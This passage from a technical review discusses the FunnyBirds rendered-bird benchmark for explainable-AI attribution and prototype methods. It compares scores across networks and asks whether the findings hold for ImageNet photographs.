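A bigger concern is that the completeness score is closer to an upper limit than to what a user should expect, because it depends on a well-chosen threshold as well as on the explanation. Hesse and colleagues can find the best threshold because they know which parts matter to the network. A person looking at a heat map of a photograph doesn't know this and has to guess the threshold. For the example bird, the list is correct for thresholds from 15% to just under 20%, but at 1.6% it would contain all five parts.

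Both problems are easy to fix. The renderer can produce new birds, so an experimenter can choose the threshold on one set of images and calculate the scores on another. Plotting the four scores against t would show whether a method works over a wide range of thresholds or only near its best one. Single deletion and target sensitivity don't use t, so neither problem affects them.

### A checklist for reporting

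An evaluation of this kind involves enough choices that two groups could get different scores for the same explanation method. A report should include the following:

- The network, its accuracy and how its training handled incomplete birds. Background independence (the share of background objects that don't matter to the network) belongs here too.
- The exact interface functions, including whether part scores are sums or averages, how far the masks extend beyond the parts, and what happens to negative values. For prototypes, readers also need to know whether the scores come from boxes or similarity maps.
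- The value of t for each method and the images used to choose it, preferably with results for other thresholds.
- All six test scores, with "undefined" where a test doesn't apply. If there is a summary score, its formula should be next to it.
- Scores for explanations that ignore the network, such as an outline of the bird, a uniform map and a fixed order of parts.
- The measured drops in logits, at least for some images, so that readers can tell a serious ranking error from a swap between two negligible parts. If the experimenter also removed parts together, the report should say whether the Shapley values give the same order.
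- The variation between training runs. When Hesse and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 twice, the preservation and deletion checks changed by 0.10 to 0.13, while no explanation score for VGG16 or ResNet-50 changed by more than 0.071. A difference of 0.05 between two methods on a single vision transformer may therefore not survive retraining.

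## What the tests have found about explanation methods

In 2023, Hesse and colleagues applied the six tests to 24 combinations of a network and an explanation method. Most methods identified the important parts fairly well but were much less reliable at ranking them by influence. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use the same rendered birds to test newer methods, although in each case the researchers were testing their own method.

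### The methods in the 2023 comparison

Six methods work on all three standard networks (VGG16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16), which gives 18 combinations. Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients are based on gradients. Absolute Integrated Gradients drops the signs of the Integrated Gradients scores, so its scores don't show whether a pixel raises or lowers the logit. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the feature maps of a late layer and produces a coarse heat map. RISE and LIME mask the image at random.

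Two further methods, attention rollout and Chefer LRP, explain only the vision transformer. Chefer LRP is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers. Its maps differ from one species to another, unlike those of rollout.

The last four combinations are networks with built-in explanations. BagNet scores small patches of 33 by 33 pixels separately and averages the results, so the patch scores form the explanation. B-cos networks learn weights that align with the relevant patterns in the input. ProtoPNet compares image patches with stored prototypes. X-DNN is a ResNet-50 without bias terms (the constants that a network adds in each layer), which makes Integrated Gradients quick to compute. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth had developed X-DNN themselves. Its summary score was 0.79, slightly below the 0.81 of Integrated Gradients on an ordinary ResNet-50.

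### How well the methods rank the parts

The single-deletion score SD is a rescaled rank correlation. The average correlation between an explanation's ranking of the parts and their ranking by measured drop is ρ = 2 · SD − 1. The table lists this correlation for nine of the combinations, calculated from the scores that Hesse and colleagues report.

| Network and explanation | Single-deletion score | Rank correlation | Summary score |
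|---|---|---|---|
| RISE on ViT-B/16 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| BagNet | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM on VGG16 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Chefer LRP on ViT-B/16 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| B-cos network | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Input×Gradient on ViT-B/16 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.24 | −0.52 | 0.48 |

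With five parts, an explanation that swaps the most influential part with the third gets a correlation of 0.6. One that puts the third and fourth parts ahead of the first and second gets 0.2. Even the best method in the table therefore does about as well as if it made the smaller of these mistakes in every image, and Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 does about as well as if it made the larger one. The median correlation over the 21 combinations with a defined score is 0.30. (LIME has no part scores, so its three combinations don't count.)

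Hesse and colleagues call correctness a weakness of all the methods they examined and offer two possible reasons. The methods may be unable to show how much each part matters, or one number per pixel may be too simple to describe the network.

BagNet's score suggests that converting maps into part scores also lowers the correlation. Each BagNet logit is an average over separate patches, which is close to the simplified model that the single-deletion test assumes, and BagNet's map shows the actual contributions to the logit. We would therefore expect a correlation near 1, but it is 0.52. This is probably because a patch centred up to 16 pixels outside the beak can still contain some of the beak. Removing the beak changes that patch's contribution, but the beak's part score only covers the beak and about two pixels around it. Coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's probably lose relevance in the same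 way, so a low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the explanation misrepresents the network.

ProtoPNet's −0.52 needs a different explanation, because a random order would average about 0, so something must be reversing the order. Hesse and colleagues cite its poor localisation and earlier findings that its similarities make little sense to people. The way they converted its explanations into part scores probably contributed, because they used boxes, and similarity maps can rank the parts differently.

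### Strengths and weaknesses by method

The methods do better at listing the important parts. Integrated Gradients reaches a completeness of 0.95 on VGG16, 0.86 on ResNet-50 and 0.88 on ViT-B/16, and LIME scores similarly, at 0.91, 0.86 and 0.90. These scores are less impressive given the 0.83 calculated earlier for an outline of the bird. Nine of the 24 combinations score below that, including RISE on all three networks. Hesse and colleagues suggest that coarse maps miss parts because the parts are fairly small.

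Of the methods that work on all three networks, Integrated Gradients has the highest average summary score, at 0.83. Absolute Integrated Gradients averages 0.78, Grad-CAM 0.74, RISE 0.72 and Input×Gradient 0.63. Taking absolute values slightly raises completeness on every network but lowers contrastivity, from 0.91 to 0.74 on ViT-B/16. Hesse and colleagues suspect that negative values help mark regions that don't belong to the species in question. This would explain the drop in contrastivity, because a red tail that lowers the logit of species A looks like evidence for A once the sign is removed.

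The summary score needs to be broken down to see how Grad-CAM differs between models. Its summary score is slightly lower on ViT-B/16 (0.66) than on ResNet-50 (0.69), but its completeness and correctness are both higher (0.81 and 0.70, compared with 0.74 and 0.55). Its contrastivity on ViT-B/16 is only 0.48, about the level of random part scores. Grad-CAM therefore gives a reasonable picture of which parts matter to the transformer, but it can't show what supports one species over another.

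RISE depends on the network in a different way, with a rank correlation of 0.58 on ViT-B/16 but 0.12 on ResNet-50. RISE masks images, and Jain and colleagues found that masking disrupts ResNet-50 much more than a vision transformer. That could account for the gap, but RISE reaches 0.46 on VGG16, which is also a convolutional network, so missingness bias is unlikely to be the full explanation. The training images for the FunnyBirds networks also included incomplete birds, though no masks.

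BagNet has the highest summary score, 0.90, with perfect accuracy after rounding. Hesse and colleagues attribute this to its structure, which suits an attribution map because it processes regions more independently. The score therefore depends partly on the network, and applying BagNet's kind of map to a network that combines distant regions would not make that network equally easy to explain.

### Which differences are large enough to matter

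To see how much scores depend on chance in training, Hesse and colleagues trained each of the three standard networks twice and compared the scores of Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient between runs. The summary score changed by up to 0.039 on ViT-B/16, 0.023 on VGG16 and 0.008 on ResNet-50. The single-deletion score changed by up to 0.031, equivalent to a change of 0.062 in rank correlation. Two runs give only a rough idea of the variation, and a third could differ by more than 0.039.

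Some of the paper's conclusions pass this test easily. All the methods that work on both VGG16 and ResNet-50 score higher on VGG16. The gap in the summary score is 0.04 for Integrated Gradients and 0.17 for Grad-CAM, while neither network's own scores changed by more than 0.023. LIME's relevant score, completeness, is 0.05 higher on VGG16. This VGG16 therefore seems to have been easier to explain than this ResNet-50, although the comparison doesn't show which difference between them is responsible.

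Other conclusions are weaker. Hesse and colleagues note that the order of the methods changes from network to network, and give RISE and Input×Gradient as an example. RISE leads Input×Gradient by 0.09 on VGG16 and 0.20 on ViT-B/16, but trails it by just 0.02 on ResNet-50. Grad-CAM is a better example because it scores about the same as Integrated Gradients on VGG16 (0.86 and 0.85) but 0.12 lower on ResNet-50.

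The researchers also say that the B-cos network outperforms competing methods on the same type of network, but its summary score is only 0.01 higher than that of Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 (0.82 compared with 0.81). These averages are close because two larger differences nearly cancel. The B-cos network scores 0.10 higher in correctness (0.69 compared with 0.59), and Integrated Gradients scores 0.09 higher in contrastivity (0.98 compared with 0.89). Both gaps are several times larger than the changes in those scores when the team retrained ResNet-50. The B-cos network is therefore the better choice for finding out which parts mattered most, while Integrated Gradients is better for finding out why the classifier preferred one species to another.

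### Two studies of particular methods

Hesse and colleagues also used the birds to test whether explanations make sense to people, a quality they call coherence. They designed two tests that don't involve removing parts, one for ProtoPNet and one for counterfactual visual explanations. Both use the renderer's masks, so they can be fully automatic, whereas earlier work needed human participants.

For the ProtoPNet test, Hesse and colleagues assume that a beak doesn't look like a wing to most people, so an image patch and its matching prototype should share at least one type of part. Only 510 of the 1,000 patches they examined did. Of the patches, 26.3% touched none of the bird's five parts (the neutral body doesn't count as one), and 18.5% contained four or all five.

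The figure of 510 probably overstates ProtoPNet's performance, because a patch that contains nearly the whole bird will share a part with almost any prototype that shows a bird part. If all three figures describe the same 1,000 patches and all 185 large patches matched, then 325 of the 552 patches with one to three parts matched, or 59%. Knowing how often randomly paired patches match would help show how much of the 59% comes from real similarity.

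Counterfactual visual explanations show what would have to change for a classifier to choose a different class. The method takes one image from each of two species and computes a grid of internal features for each image. It then replaces cells in the first grid with cells from the second, choosing the replacements that push the prediction most strongly towards the second species. The explanation highlights the locations of these cells in both images. A reader would expect a beak to replace a beak, so Hesse and colleagues counted the swaps in which the two locations had no part in common.

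| Birds compared | Same viewpoint | Different viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| One part differs | 1.65 mismatched swaps | 1.3 |
| Several parts differ (4.07 on average with the same viewpoint) | 2.75 | 2.62 |

These results are for VGG16. The number of differing parts affects the count of mismatched swaps more than the viewpoint does, and changing the viewpoint slightly lowers the count. But birds that differ in more parts probably also need more swaps, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean that a larger share of the swaps is wrong. The top left figure is the strongest evidence against the method, because those two birds share a pose and differ in only one part. One matching swap would describe the whole difference, but the method adds between one and two swaps that join unlike parts.

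A mismatched swap can still be faithful to the network. Each cell in a late layer contains information from a wide area of the image, so a cell over the neck may carry evidence about the beak, and moving it may change the prediction. In that case, the method has found features that matter to the network but highlights the wrong place. Similarly, if a ProtoPNet responds to a foot as it does to a beak, a faithful explanation would have to pair them, even if the pair looks odd to a person.

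### Newer prototype methods

*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) addresses prototypes that mix unrelated things. It starts from PIP-Net, a prototype network that shares prototypes between classes, and lets a user split a prototype in two. For example, the patches that most strongly activate a prototype might show a red wing with a leg in some images and only a leg in others. The user sorts some of these patches into two groups. The program then copies the prototype and trains the original on one group and the copy on the other, while the rest of the feature extractor stays fixed. Afterwards, it fine-tunes the weights that connect the two prototypes to the classes.

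The paper measures success on FunnyBirds with pattern purity, which is 1/k, where k is the number of different combinations of parts in the ten patches with the highest activation. The prototype above has a purity of ½, and splitting it cleanly would give two prototypes with a purity of 1 each. The measure ignores proportions, so nine patches of one kind and one of another also give ½. Pattern purity rose as the program split more prototypes. The largest gains came early, as we would expect, because the program began with the most inconsistent prototypes. The network's accuracy on FunnyBirds fell as the number of splits grew. The paper presents the method as preserving accuracy, which was true for ten splits on photographs of birds but apparently not for long series of splits on rendered birds.

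This experiment shows that prototypes can become more consistent. It uses the images and masks but none of the part-removal tests, so it doesn't measure whether the prototypes describe the network more accurately.

*ProtoQuant* (February 2026) has an overall FunnyBirds score of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for InfoDisent, an earlier method for frozen networks, and 0.48 for ProtoPNet. The method keeps an existing network frozen and learns a codebook, a fixed list of feature vectors that serve as prototypes. It finds the strongest match for each codebook entry across all positions in the image, then adds these matches up with non-negative weights to get the class scores.

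*ProtoQuant*'s lead over ProtoPNet is large, but ProtoPNet's 0.48 is also its score from 2023, which depended on boxes that may have misrepresented its explanations. Part of the gap could also come from how each explanation is converted into part scores. The lead over InfoDisent, a more demanding comparison, is 0.05, only slightly more than the largest change between two training runs. *ProtoQuant* improves on other prototype methods but scores below a good attribution map, since Integrated Gradients scored between 0.81 and 0.85 in 2023. Unlike an attribution map, a prototype shows the reader an example of what the network is matching.

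### Newer attribution methods

ConEx (2026), from Elisha and colleagues, builds a heat map out of named concepts such as "yellow beak". It locates each concept k in the image, multiplies this location map by a relevance map from layer-wise relevance propagation, and weights the result by

w = (p(x) − p(x without k)) / p(x),

where p is the probability of the class and "without k" means that the program has set the pixels in the concept's region to zero. The final map adds up the weighted concepts.

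On photographs, ConEx finds its concepts automatically, but for FunnyBirds, Elisha and colleagues supplied the beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail as the concepts. This gave ConEx the units that the test would remove, which none of the other methods had. ConEx also calculates its weights from a cruder version of the same removal. The table shows the scores for the pre-trained ResNet-50 that Hesse and colleagues provide, with results from 2023 for comparison. Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM are relatives of Grad-CAM that don't use gradients, and Iterated Integrated Attributions extends Integrated Gradients to the network's internal layers. The averages are calculated from the three scores.

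| Explanation on ResNet-50 | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Iterated Integrated Attributions | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Score-CAM | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM (2023) | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients (2023) | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

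Elisha and colleagues' method, ConEx, scores highest in all three dimensions of their comparison, by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. They call this state of the art, but they compared ConEx only with the five baselines that had done best in their pixel-masking tests on photographs. This left out Integrated Gradients, whose 2023 scores for completeness and contrastivity are higher than ConEx's.

Comparing scores between the two papers is risky. The two Grad-CAM rows use the same type of network, and the networks themselves should be identical, yet their contrastivity scores differ by 0.10, more than twice ConEx's lead over its closest competitor. Details such as the choice of layer or the treatment of negative values could explain the difference. The table therefore doesn't show that Integrated Gradients is better than ConEx, but supporting the claim that ConEx is the best available method would require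 a direct comparison.

The correctness score is the most informative here. If the removal were clean and the other logits didn't change, w would rank the parts in the same order as the measured drops, because the probability falls whenever the target logit does. ConEx should therefore have an advantage in this test, but its score of 0.64 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.28. Zeroing pixels doesn't remove a part cleanly, and multiplying the weights by maps whose sums depend on a part's size can also change the order. An experimenter could find out which of these two effects matters more by scoring the parts with w alone.

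Myana and colleagues (2026) modify Integrated Gradients to make its maps less noisy. Their method, ERIG, also follows a path from a baseline image to the real one, and at each step it divides the change in the output among the pixels. If g_i is the gradient at pixel i, the pixel's share of that step is

w_i = exp(g_i²/τ) / Σ_j exp(g_j²/τ).

The shares are positive and add up to 1. A small temperature τ gives most of the change to a few pixels with large gradients, and a large τ spreads it almost evenly. Myana and colleagues chose τ = 3 for several networks. This makes the map less sensitive to sudden jumps in the gradient, and in their experiments on photographs, stability under small changes to the image improved the most.

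In the reported FunnyBirds averages over ResNet-50, VGG16 and a vision transformer, ERIG leads in completeness by 3.4% and in contrastivity by 2.1%, and its correctness is within 1.5% of the strongest baseline. If completeness is around 0.9, a 3.4% lead is about 0.03. That could be a real improvement, since all the methods explain the same networks, but it is so small that retraining those networks might change the methods' ranking.

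ERIG's lead in contrastivity is a little surprising. Its shares are all positive, so it can't show one pixel raising the output and another lowering it in the same step. In 2023, removing the signs from Integrated Gradients lowered contrastivity on all three networks. The two cases are not identical, because ERIG keeps the sign of each step as a whole, but ERIG's lead suggests that pixel-level signs are not essential for telling species apart.

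Neither ConEx nor ERIG makes much progress on correctness, where the 2023 methods were weakest. On ResNet-50, ConEx scores only 0.03 higher on correctness than its best competitor, even though it uses information about the parts, and ERIG doesn't lead in correctness. Researchers who develop a method also choose its settings and competitors, so an independent group running all the methods with the same code would provide stronger evidence than any of the papers.

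### Averages and the choice of metric

Hesse and colleagues published the FunnyBirds scores as averages over the test images, without the spread between images. Suppose a method had an average rank correlation of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its explanations would be nearly perfect for some images and no better than a random order for others. The average over 500 images would still be precise, with a standard error of about 0.02. But a user usually has a single explanation and can't tell whether it is one of the good ones. The average correlation of 0.18 for Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 could also come from a mixture of accurate and badly wrong maps.

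The choice of metric can also decide which explanation rates higher, because rank correlation ignores the sizes of the scores and other metrics don't. The example bird's beak, wings, tail, feet and eyes have measured drops of 4.0, 2.5, 1.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Explanation A gives them scores of 4.0, 2.5, 1.5, 0.1 and 0.4, so it only swaps the two negligible parts. Explanation B gives them 96, 1.3, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6, which puts them in the right order but attributes almost everything to the beak.

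| Explanation | Rank correlation | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.996 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.82 |

A does better on cosine similarity, which compares the proportions of the scores, while B does better on rank correlation. Most people would learn more about this classifier from A, since B hides the influence of the wings and tail. But B would be more useful to someone who only wants to know the order in which to inspect the parts. The single-deletion test of FunnyBirds uses only rank correlation, so a method that does better than another on this test could do worse under a metric that accounts for the sizes of the scores.

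## Whether results on rendered images hold for photographs

FunnyBirds shows how well explanation methods describe classifiers of cartoon-like birds, but most people who use these methods want to explain a classifier of photographs. A method could work well on one kind of image and badly on the other.

The main argument for rendered images is control. The experimenter can remove a whole beak and nothing else, knows which parts exist, and can train the classifier on every combination of missing parts. If an explanation then disagrees with the measured drops in the classifier's output, filler colours and mask edges can't be the cause. Hesse and colleagues compare this with laboratory research, which gives up some realism to control the variables. Rendered images can also refute a general claim, since a method that misranks the five parts of a cartoon bird doesn't rank features correctly for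 image classifiers in general.

Success on rendered birds proves less, because photographs contain difficulties that FunnyBirds leaves out. All birds of one FunnyBirds species have identical parts, while real goldfinches vary with sex and season. Real backgrounds are often related to the class, as water is to ducks. ImageNet also has 1,000 classes, compared with 50 in FunnyBirds. A network trained on photographs may therefore solve its task in a messier way, which an explanation would have to describe. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024) say in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* that synthetic datasets give only limited guarantees for realistic settings. Anyone who relies on explanations of a particular classifier also has reason to test them on that classifier and the images it will receive.

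### A single-deletion test for photographs

In 2024, Hesse and colleagues developed a counterpart to the FunnyBirds single-deletion test for photographs, the in-domain single-deletion score. They divide each ImageNet photograph into 16 patches and fine-tune an already trained network for 30 epochs. In half of the training images, they replace one random patch with the mean colour. To test an explanation, they blank each patch in turn, measure the drop in the target logit, and add up the attribution map's values inside the patch. The score is

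average over all images of ρ(attribution sums of the 16 patches, logit drops of the 16 patches),

where ρ is the rank correlation. Unlike the FunnyBirds score, this one is not rescaled, so a random order scores 0 on average and a perfect one scores 1.

"In-domain" means the test images resemble the training images. The test compares each intact photograph with 16 versions, each missing one patch. If we count the intact photograph once per comparison, half of the test inputs are intact and half lack one patch, as in the fine-tuning.

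The blank patch can't reveal the class because its position is random. If C is the class and M the mask, the information that the mask gives about the class is

I(C; M) = H(M) − H(M | C),

where H measures uncertainty. In a training image with one blank patch, there are 16 equally likely positions, so H(M) is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Someone who knows that the photograph shows a beagle still has the same 16 possibilities, so H(M | C) is also 4 bits and the difference is zero. A mask shaped like the beagle's ears would not have this guarantee.

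Getting this guarantee means removing patches, which don't line up with the parts of an object. One patch may contain a dog's eye, half an ear and some of the sofa behind the dog, and the drop in the logit can't show which of them mattered. The dog's head may also extend over four patches. Blanking one leaves most of the head visible, so all four drops could be small even if the network relies entirely on the head. Smaller patches would give more detail, but with 64 patches most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, which is too close together for a useful comparison.

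The other choices in the procedure matter little. When Hesse and colleagues filled the patches with random values or a blurred image instead, the rankings of the methods correlated with the original at 0.99 and 0.96. Across five fine-tuning runs, the correlations were at least 0.996.

### Whether fine-tuning changes the network

The test measures the fine-tuned network, which might use different features from the original. Fine-tuning raised ResNet-50's accuracy on intact photographs slightly, from 76.1% to 76.9%. When the team blanked the patch whose loss did the most damage, accuracy was 41.9% before fine-tuning and 54.0% afterwards. Fine-tuning probably made the network less sensitive to blank patches themselves, but it may also have made the network rely more on the remaining patches, which would alter the influences the test is supposed to measure.

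Hesse and colleagues therefore compared the networks before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changed the probability of the target class by 0.049 on average for ResNet-50 and by 0.028 for VGG16, while the original ResNet-50 and VGG16 differed from each other by 0.133. The Grad-CAM maps also differed much less before and after fine-tuning (by 0.047 and 0.039) than between the two architectures (by 0.193). For randomly chosen channels in the last convolutional layer, much the same photographs caused the strongest responses before and after fine-tuning.

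These checks make it unlikely that fine-tuning produced a fundamentally different classifier. But the difference between two architectures is a lenient standard, and 0.049 is more than a third of 0.133. A stricter control would be a copy of ResNet-50 fine-tuned for the same 30 epochs on intact photographs only. Comparing the two fine-tuned copies would show how much of the change comes from the blank patches.

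Testing the original network would avoid this problem, but images with parts removed would again be unfamiliar to it. The choice of network also changes which method ranks first. On the original ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 0.342 and the best version of Integrated Gradients scored 0.261. After fine-tuning, Grad-CAM scored 0.236 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.255. The overall rankings were still similar, with a correlation of 0.89.

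### Which findings agree

The table compares results from the two single-deletion tests, with the FunnyBirds scores converted to correlations. "Best standard method" means the highest-scoring explanation of an ordinary ResNet-50. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image.

| Comparison | Rendered birds | ImageNet photographs | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet and the best standard method | 0.52 and 0.17 | 0.80 and 0.26 | Yes |
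| B-cos network and the best standard method | 0.38 and 0.17 | 0.31 and 0.26 | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients with and without signs | 0.17 and 0.05 | 0.20 and 0.11 | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients alone and with SmoothGrad | 0.17 and −0.04 | 0.20 and 0.05 | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and with a random one | 0.17 and 0.12 | 0.20 and 0.26 | No |
| VGG16 compared with ResNet-50 | Higher for all five shared methods | Higher for most methods | Yes |
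| ViT-B/16 compared with ResNet-50 | Higher for four of five methods | Lower for most methods | No |

Results on rendered images and photographs agree in five of the seven comparisons. That is weak evidence by itself, because if each comparison had a 50% chance of agreeing, at least five would agree about 23% of the time. The sizes of the differences and the reasons for them are more informative.

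BagNet clearly outperforms the standard methods in both tests, as we would expect from a network that averages evidence from separate small windows. Its correlation is probably higher on photographs because the patches are wider than its 33-pixel windows, so less relevance falls outside the right region than with a small part such as a beak.

Across all the networks that Hesse and colleagues tested on ImageNet photographs, the more accurate ones tended to have less faithful attribution maps. FunnyBirds could hardly have shown this trade-off, since every network reached at least 94% accuracy on its rendered birds. BagNet and ResNet-50, for example, both classify the rendered birds almost perfectly, but on ImageNet, after fine-tuning, BagNet reaches only 68.4% accuracy and ResNet-50 76.9%.

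The result for signed values is the most impressive agreement, because it went against earlier tests on photographs, which had favoured absolute values. Those tests use incremental deletion, which removes more and more pixels in the order given by the attribution map. The experimenter usually computes this map once, on the intact photograph, and keeps using it even when most of the image is gone. When Hesse and colleagues computed a new map after every step, the signed versions of Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients improved and performed best. The earlier preference for absolute values therefore seems to have come at least partly from the outdated maps. But for Input×Gradient, signed values did better than absolute values on the rendered birds and worse in the single-deletion test on photographs.

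### Where the findings differ

The most important disagreement between the two tests concerns the vision transformer. On the rendered birds, ViT-B/16 has higher single-deletion scores than ResNet-50 for every shared method except Input×Gradient. On ImageNet, most methods are less faithful to ViT-B/16 than to ResNet-50. The ranking of methods on the transformer also changes somewhat. Chefer LRP is among the better methods in both tests, but attention rollout falls from second on the birds to the middle on ImageNet.

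One possible reason is that ViT-B/16 depends less on any single patch. After fine-tuning, blanking the most damaging patch lowered its accuracy by 18 percentage points, compared with 23 for ResNet-50 and 26 for VGG16. Smaller drops are harder to rank, and the three networks' ImageNet scores follow the same order as their drops. But BagNet lost only 13 points and had the highest score, so small drops can't be the whole explanation. The networks' training also differed. The bird classifiers learned from images with up to five parts missing, while the ImageNet networks never received an image with more than one blank patch.

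The disagreement about baselines is less serious. For Integrated Gradients, an all-zero baseline did better on the birds and a baseline of random values did better on ImageNet. The two correlations on the birds differ by only 0.05, about as much as the Integrated Gradients correlation changed when the team retrained ResNet-50, so the difference may be partly chance. Either way, someone who wants to explain a classifier's predictions on photographs should choose the baseline by testing it on photographs.

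Results on ImageNet also help answer questions that the rendered birds left open. Deeper and wider versions of ResNet had less faithful attribution maps. Removing batch normalisation, a step that rescales values inside the network, improved the maps, and removing the bias terms as well improved most of them further. The closest comparison on the birds uses Integrated Gradients, which had a single-deletion score of 0.60 on the bias-free X-DNN and 0.59 on ResNet-50, a difference smaller than the change between two training runs.

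### Five parts and sixteen patches

The two tests require an explanation to rank different things, so their scores are not directly comparable. In FunnyBirds, the explanation ranks five parts that the network learned to use, and the background doesn't count. On a photograph, it ranks all 16 patches, some of which may contain only sky.

As an invented example, suppose a dog fills 5 of the 16 patches and blanking any of these lowers the logit more than blanking any of the other 11. An explanation that puts the five dog patches first, but orders them randomly and the background patches randomly too, has an expected correlation of

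1 − 6 · (20 + 220)/(16 · 255) ≈ 0.65,

where 20 and 220 are the expected sums of squared rank differences among the 5 and the 11 patches. If the explanation also ranks the dog patches perfectly, the 20 disappears and the correlation rises only to 0.68. The test on photographs can therefore be mainly a test of whether the explanation finds the object. The test on the birds is entirely about which parts matter most.

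Real photographs are more complicated than this example because classifiers also use backgrounds, which may partly explain why even the best standard method scored only about 0.26. Still, the calculation shows that similar correlations in the two tests, such as 0.17 and 0.20 for Integrated Gradients, don't mean the method is equally good at the same task.

### The test can matter more than the images

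The rankings of methods are easier to compare than their scores. In their 2024 paper, Hesse and colleagues scored 19 versions of explanation methods with ResNet-50 on both rendered birds and ImageNet photographs. The correlation between the two rankings, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.67. The six versions that did best on ImageNet are all among the best eight on the birds, and the same two versions did worst on both.

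The 19 versions are not independent, because many are variants of Integrated Gradients or Grad-CAM. If we keep only the basic versions of Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, RISE, Input×Gradient and the plain gradient, the correlation is 0.60. Two random rankings of five methods would agree at least this well about one time in six. The evidence therefore suggests moderate agreement, but it doesn't show precisely how strong it is.

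Using a different test on the same photographs can change the ranking more. In the same published scores, the correlation between single deletion and incremental deletion on ImageNet is only about 0.37. Much of the disagreement between studies may therefore come from differences in what they measure, whether or not their images are rendered.

Vandersmissen and Oramas found similar disagreements in a study that used only ImageNet. They compared eight explanation methods on ResNet-50 with several tests. In the deletion test, Integrated Gradients came first and Grad-CAM seventh. In another test, they multiplied each photograph by its attribution map and measured how much the prediction score fell, and Grad-CAM came second and Integrated Gradients seventh. They identify sparsity as one property of a map that can strongly affect its scores. Sparsity probably affected the rankings in the second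 test, because multiplying a photograph by a map with only a few bright pixels removes most of the photograph.

The task can also affect how a method is judged. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, re-examined an influential study that had rejected some attribution methods because their maps hardly changed when the model did. Using simple new tasks, they showed that some of those conclusions may be due more to the original tasks than to faults in the methods. This caution applies to tests on both rendered birds and photographs.

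### More realistic scenes

In 2023, before the ImageNet test existed, Hesse and colleagues wrote that their findings "appear to translate well to real data", based on agreement with earlier studies. Those studies had also found Integrated Gradients to be strong among gradient-based methods and B-cos networks easier to explain, and one with human participants had found similar problems with ProtoPNet. But Hesse and colleagues' result on signed values contradicted the earlier tests. Their claim was a reasonable impression that had not been tested directly. The later ImageNet results support it for BagNet, B-cos networks and signed values, but not for the comparison between ResNet-50 and the vision transformer.

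Their other statement, that textured parts and photographic backgrounds left the results largely unchanged, is harder to judge because they gave no figures. Even if the changes were tiny, this experiment would address only some of the differences between renders and photographs. A network can learn to ignore a background unrelated to the species, but in real photographs the background is often informative, so training can lead a network to use it.

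Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021) published figures for a similar change in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* and found a clear effect. Their images show different combinations of a white letter, a large box and a small box on a black background. The label follows a known rule, such as "positive if both boxes are present". They checked that the network followed the rule on new images, then measured what share of an attribution map's relevance fell on the objects that mattered, counting more than half as a success. Most methods succeeded on average when the rule depended on a single object, but scores fell when the rule combined several objects, and many maps highlighted irrelevant ones.

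They then replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums and compared the methods on the combination of objects that each handled worst. Rules that combined objects were still harder than single-object rules. But scores were lower overall, and every method scored far below one half even on single-object rules.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the report that realistic backgrounds changed little in FunnyBirds, because a realistic background can make an attribution map much harder to read without changing the order of the parts. Suppose a map assigns 60 units of relevance to the beak, 30 to the tail and 10 to a black background. With a stadium behind the bird, the background's relevance rises to 100 units and the parts' relevance stays the same. The share on the parts falls from 90% to about 47%, but the beak still ranks above the tail, so the single-deletion score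 doesn't change.

Kim and colleagues suggest that scores on their synthetic images are roughly an upper bound for scores on more complicated real-world images. This is plausible when the task and the measure stay the same and only the background becomes more complex. It doesn't work as a rule for comparing FunnyBirds with ImageNet, because BagNet and Grad-CAM both have higher correlations on the ImageNet photographs.

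### Matching renders with photographs

A more direct way to test whether results hold for photographs is to photograph the same scene that the computer rendered. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) did this in *3DB* with an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Their program, also called 3DB, searches for a classifier's weaknesses by rendering objects in realistic scenes with different positions, backgrounds and textures.

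Leclerc and colleagues compared renders with photographs using a real studio room, a 3D model of it, and physical objects with digital copies. For each object, they chose five renders that the network classified correctly and five that it got wrong. They then placed the real object in the same position as in each render, aligned the camera with a phone app, and took a photograph. The network was right on both images or wrong on both in 85% of cases.

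The classifier was correct on half of the chosen renders, so agreement would have been about 50% if its results on renders were unrelated to its results on photographs. The 85% agreement is therefore good evidence that many failures on the renders were real weaknesses of the classifier. Agreement was higher for objects with simple, non-metallic surfaces, such as a bowl, a mug and a sandal, than for a hammer and a drill. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that more precise textures might help, because scanning an object doesn't capture how metal reflects light.

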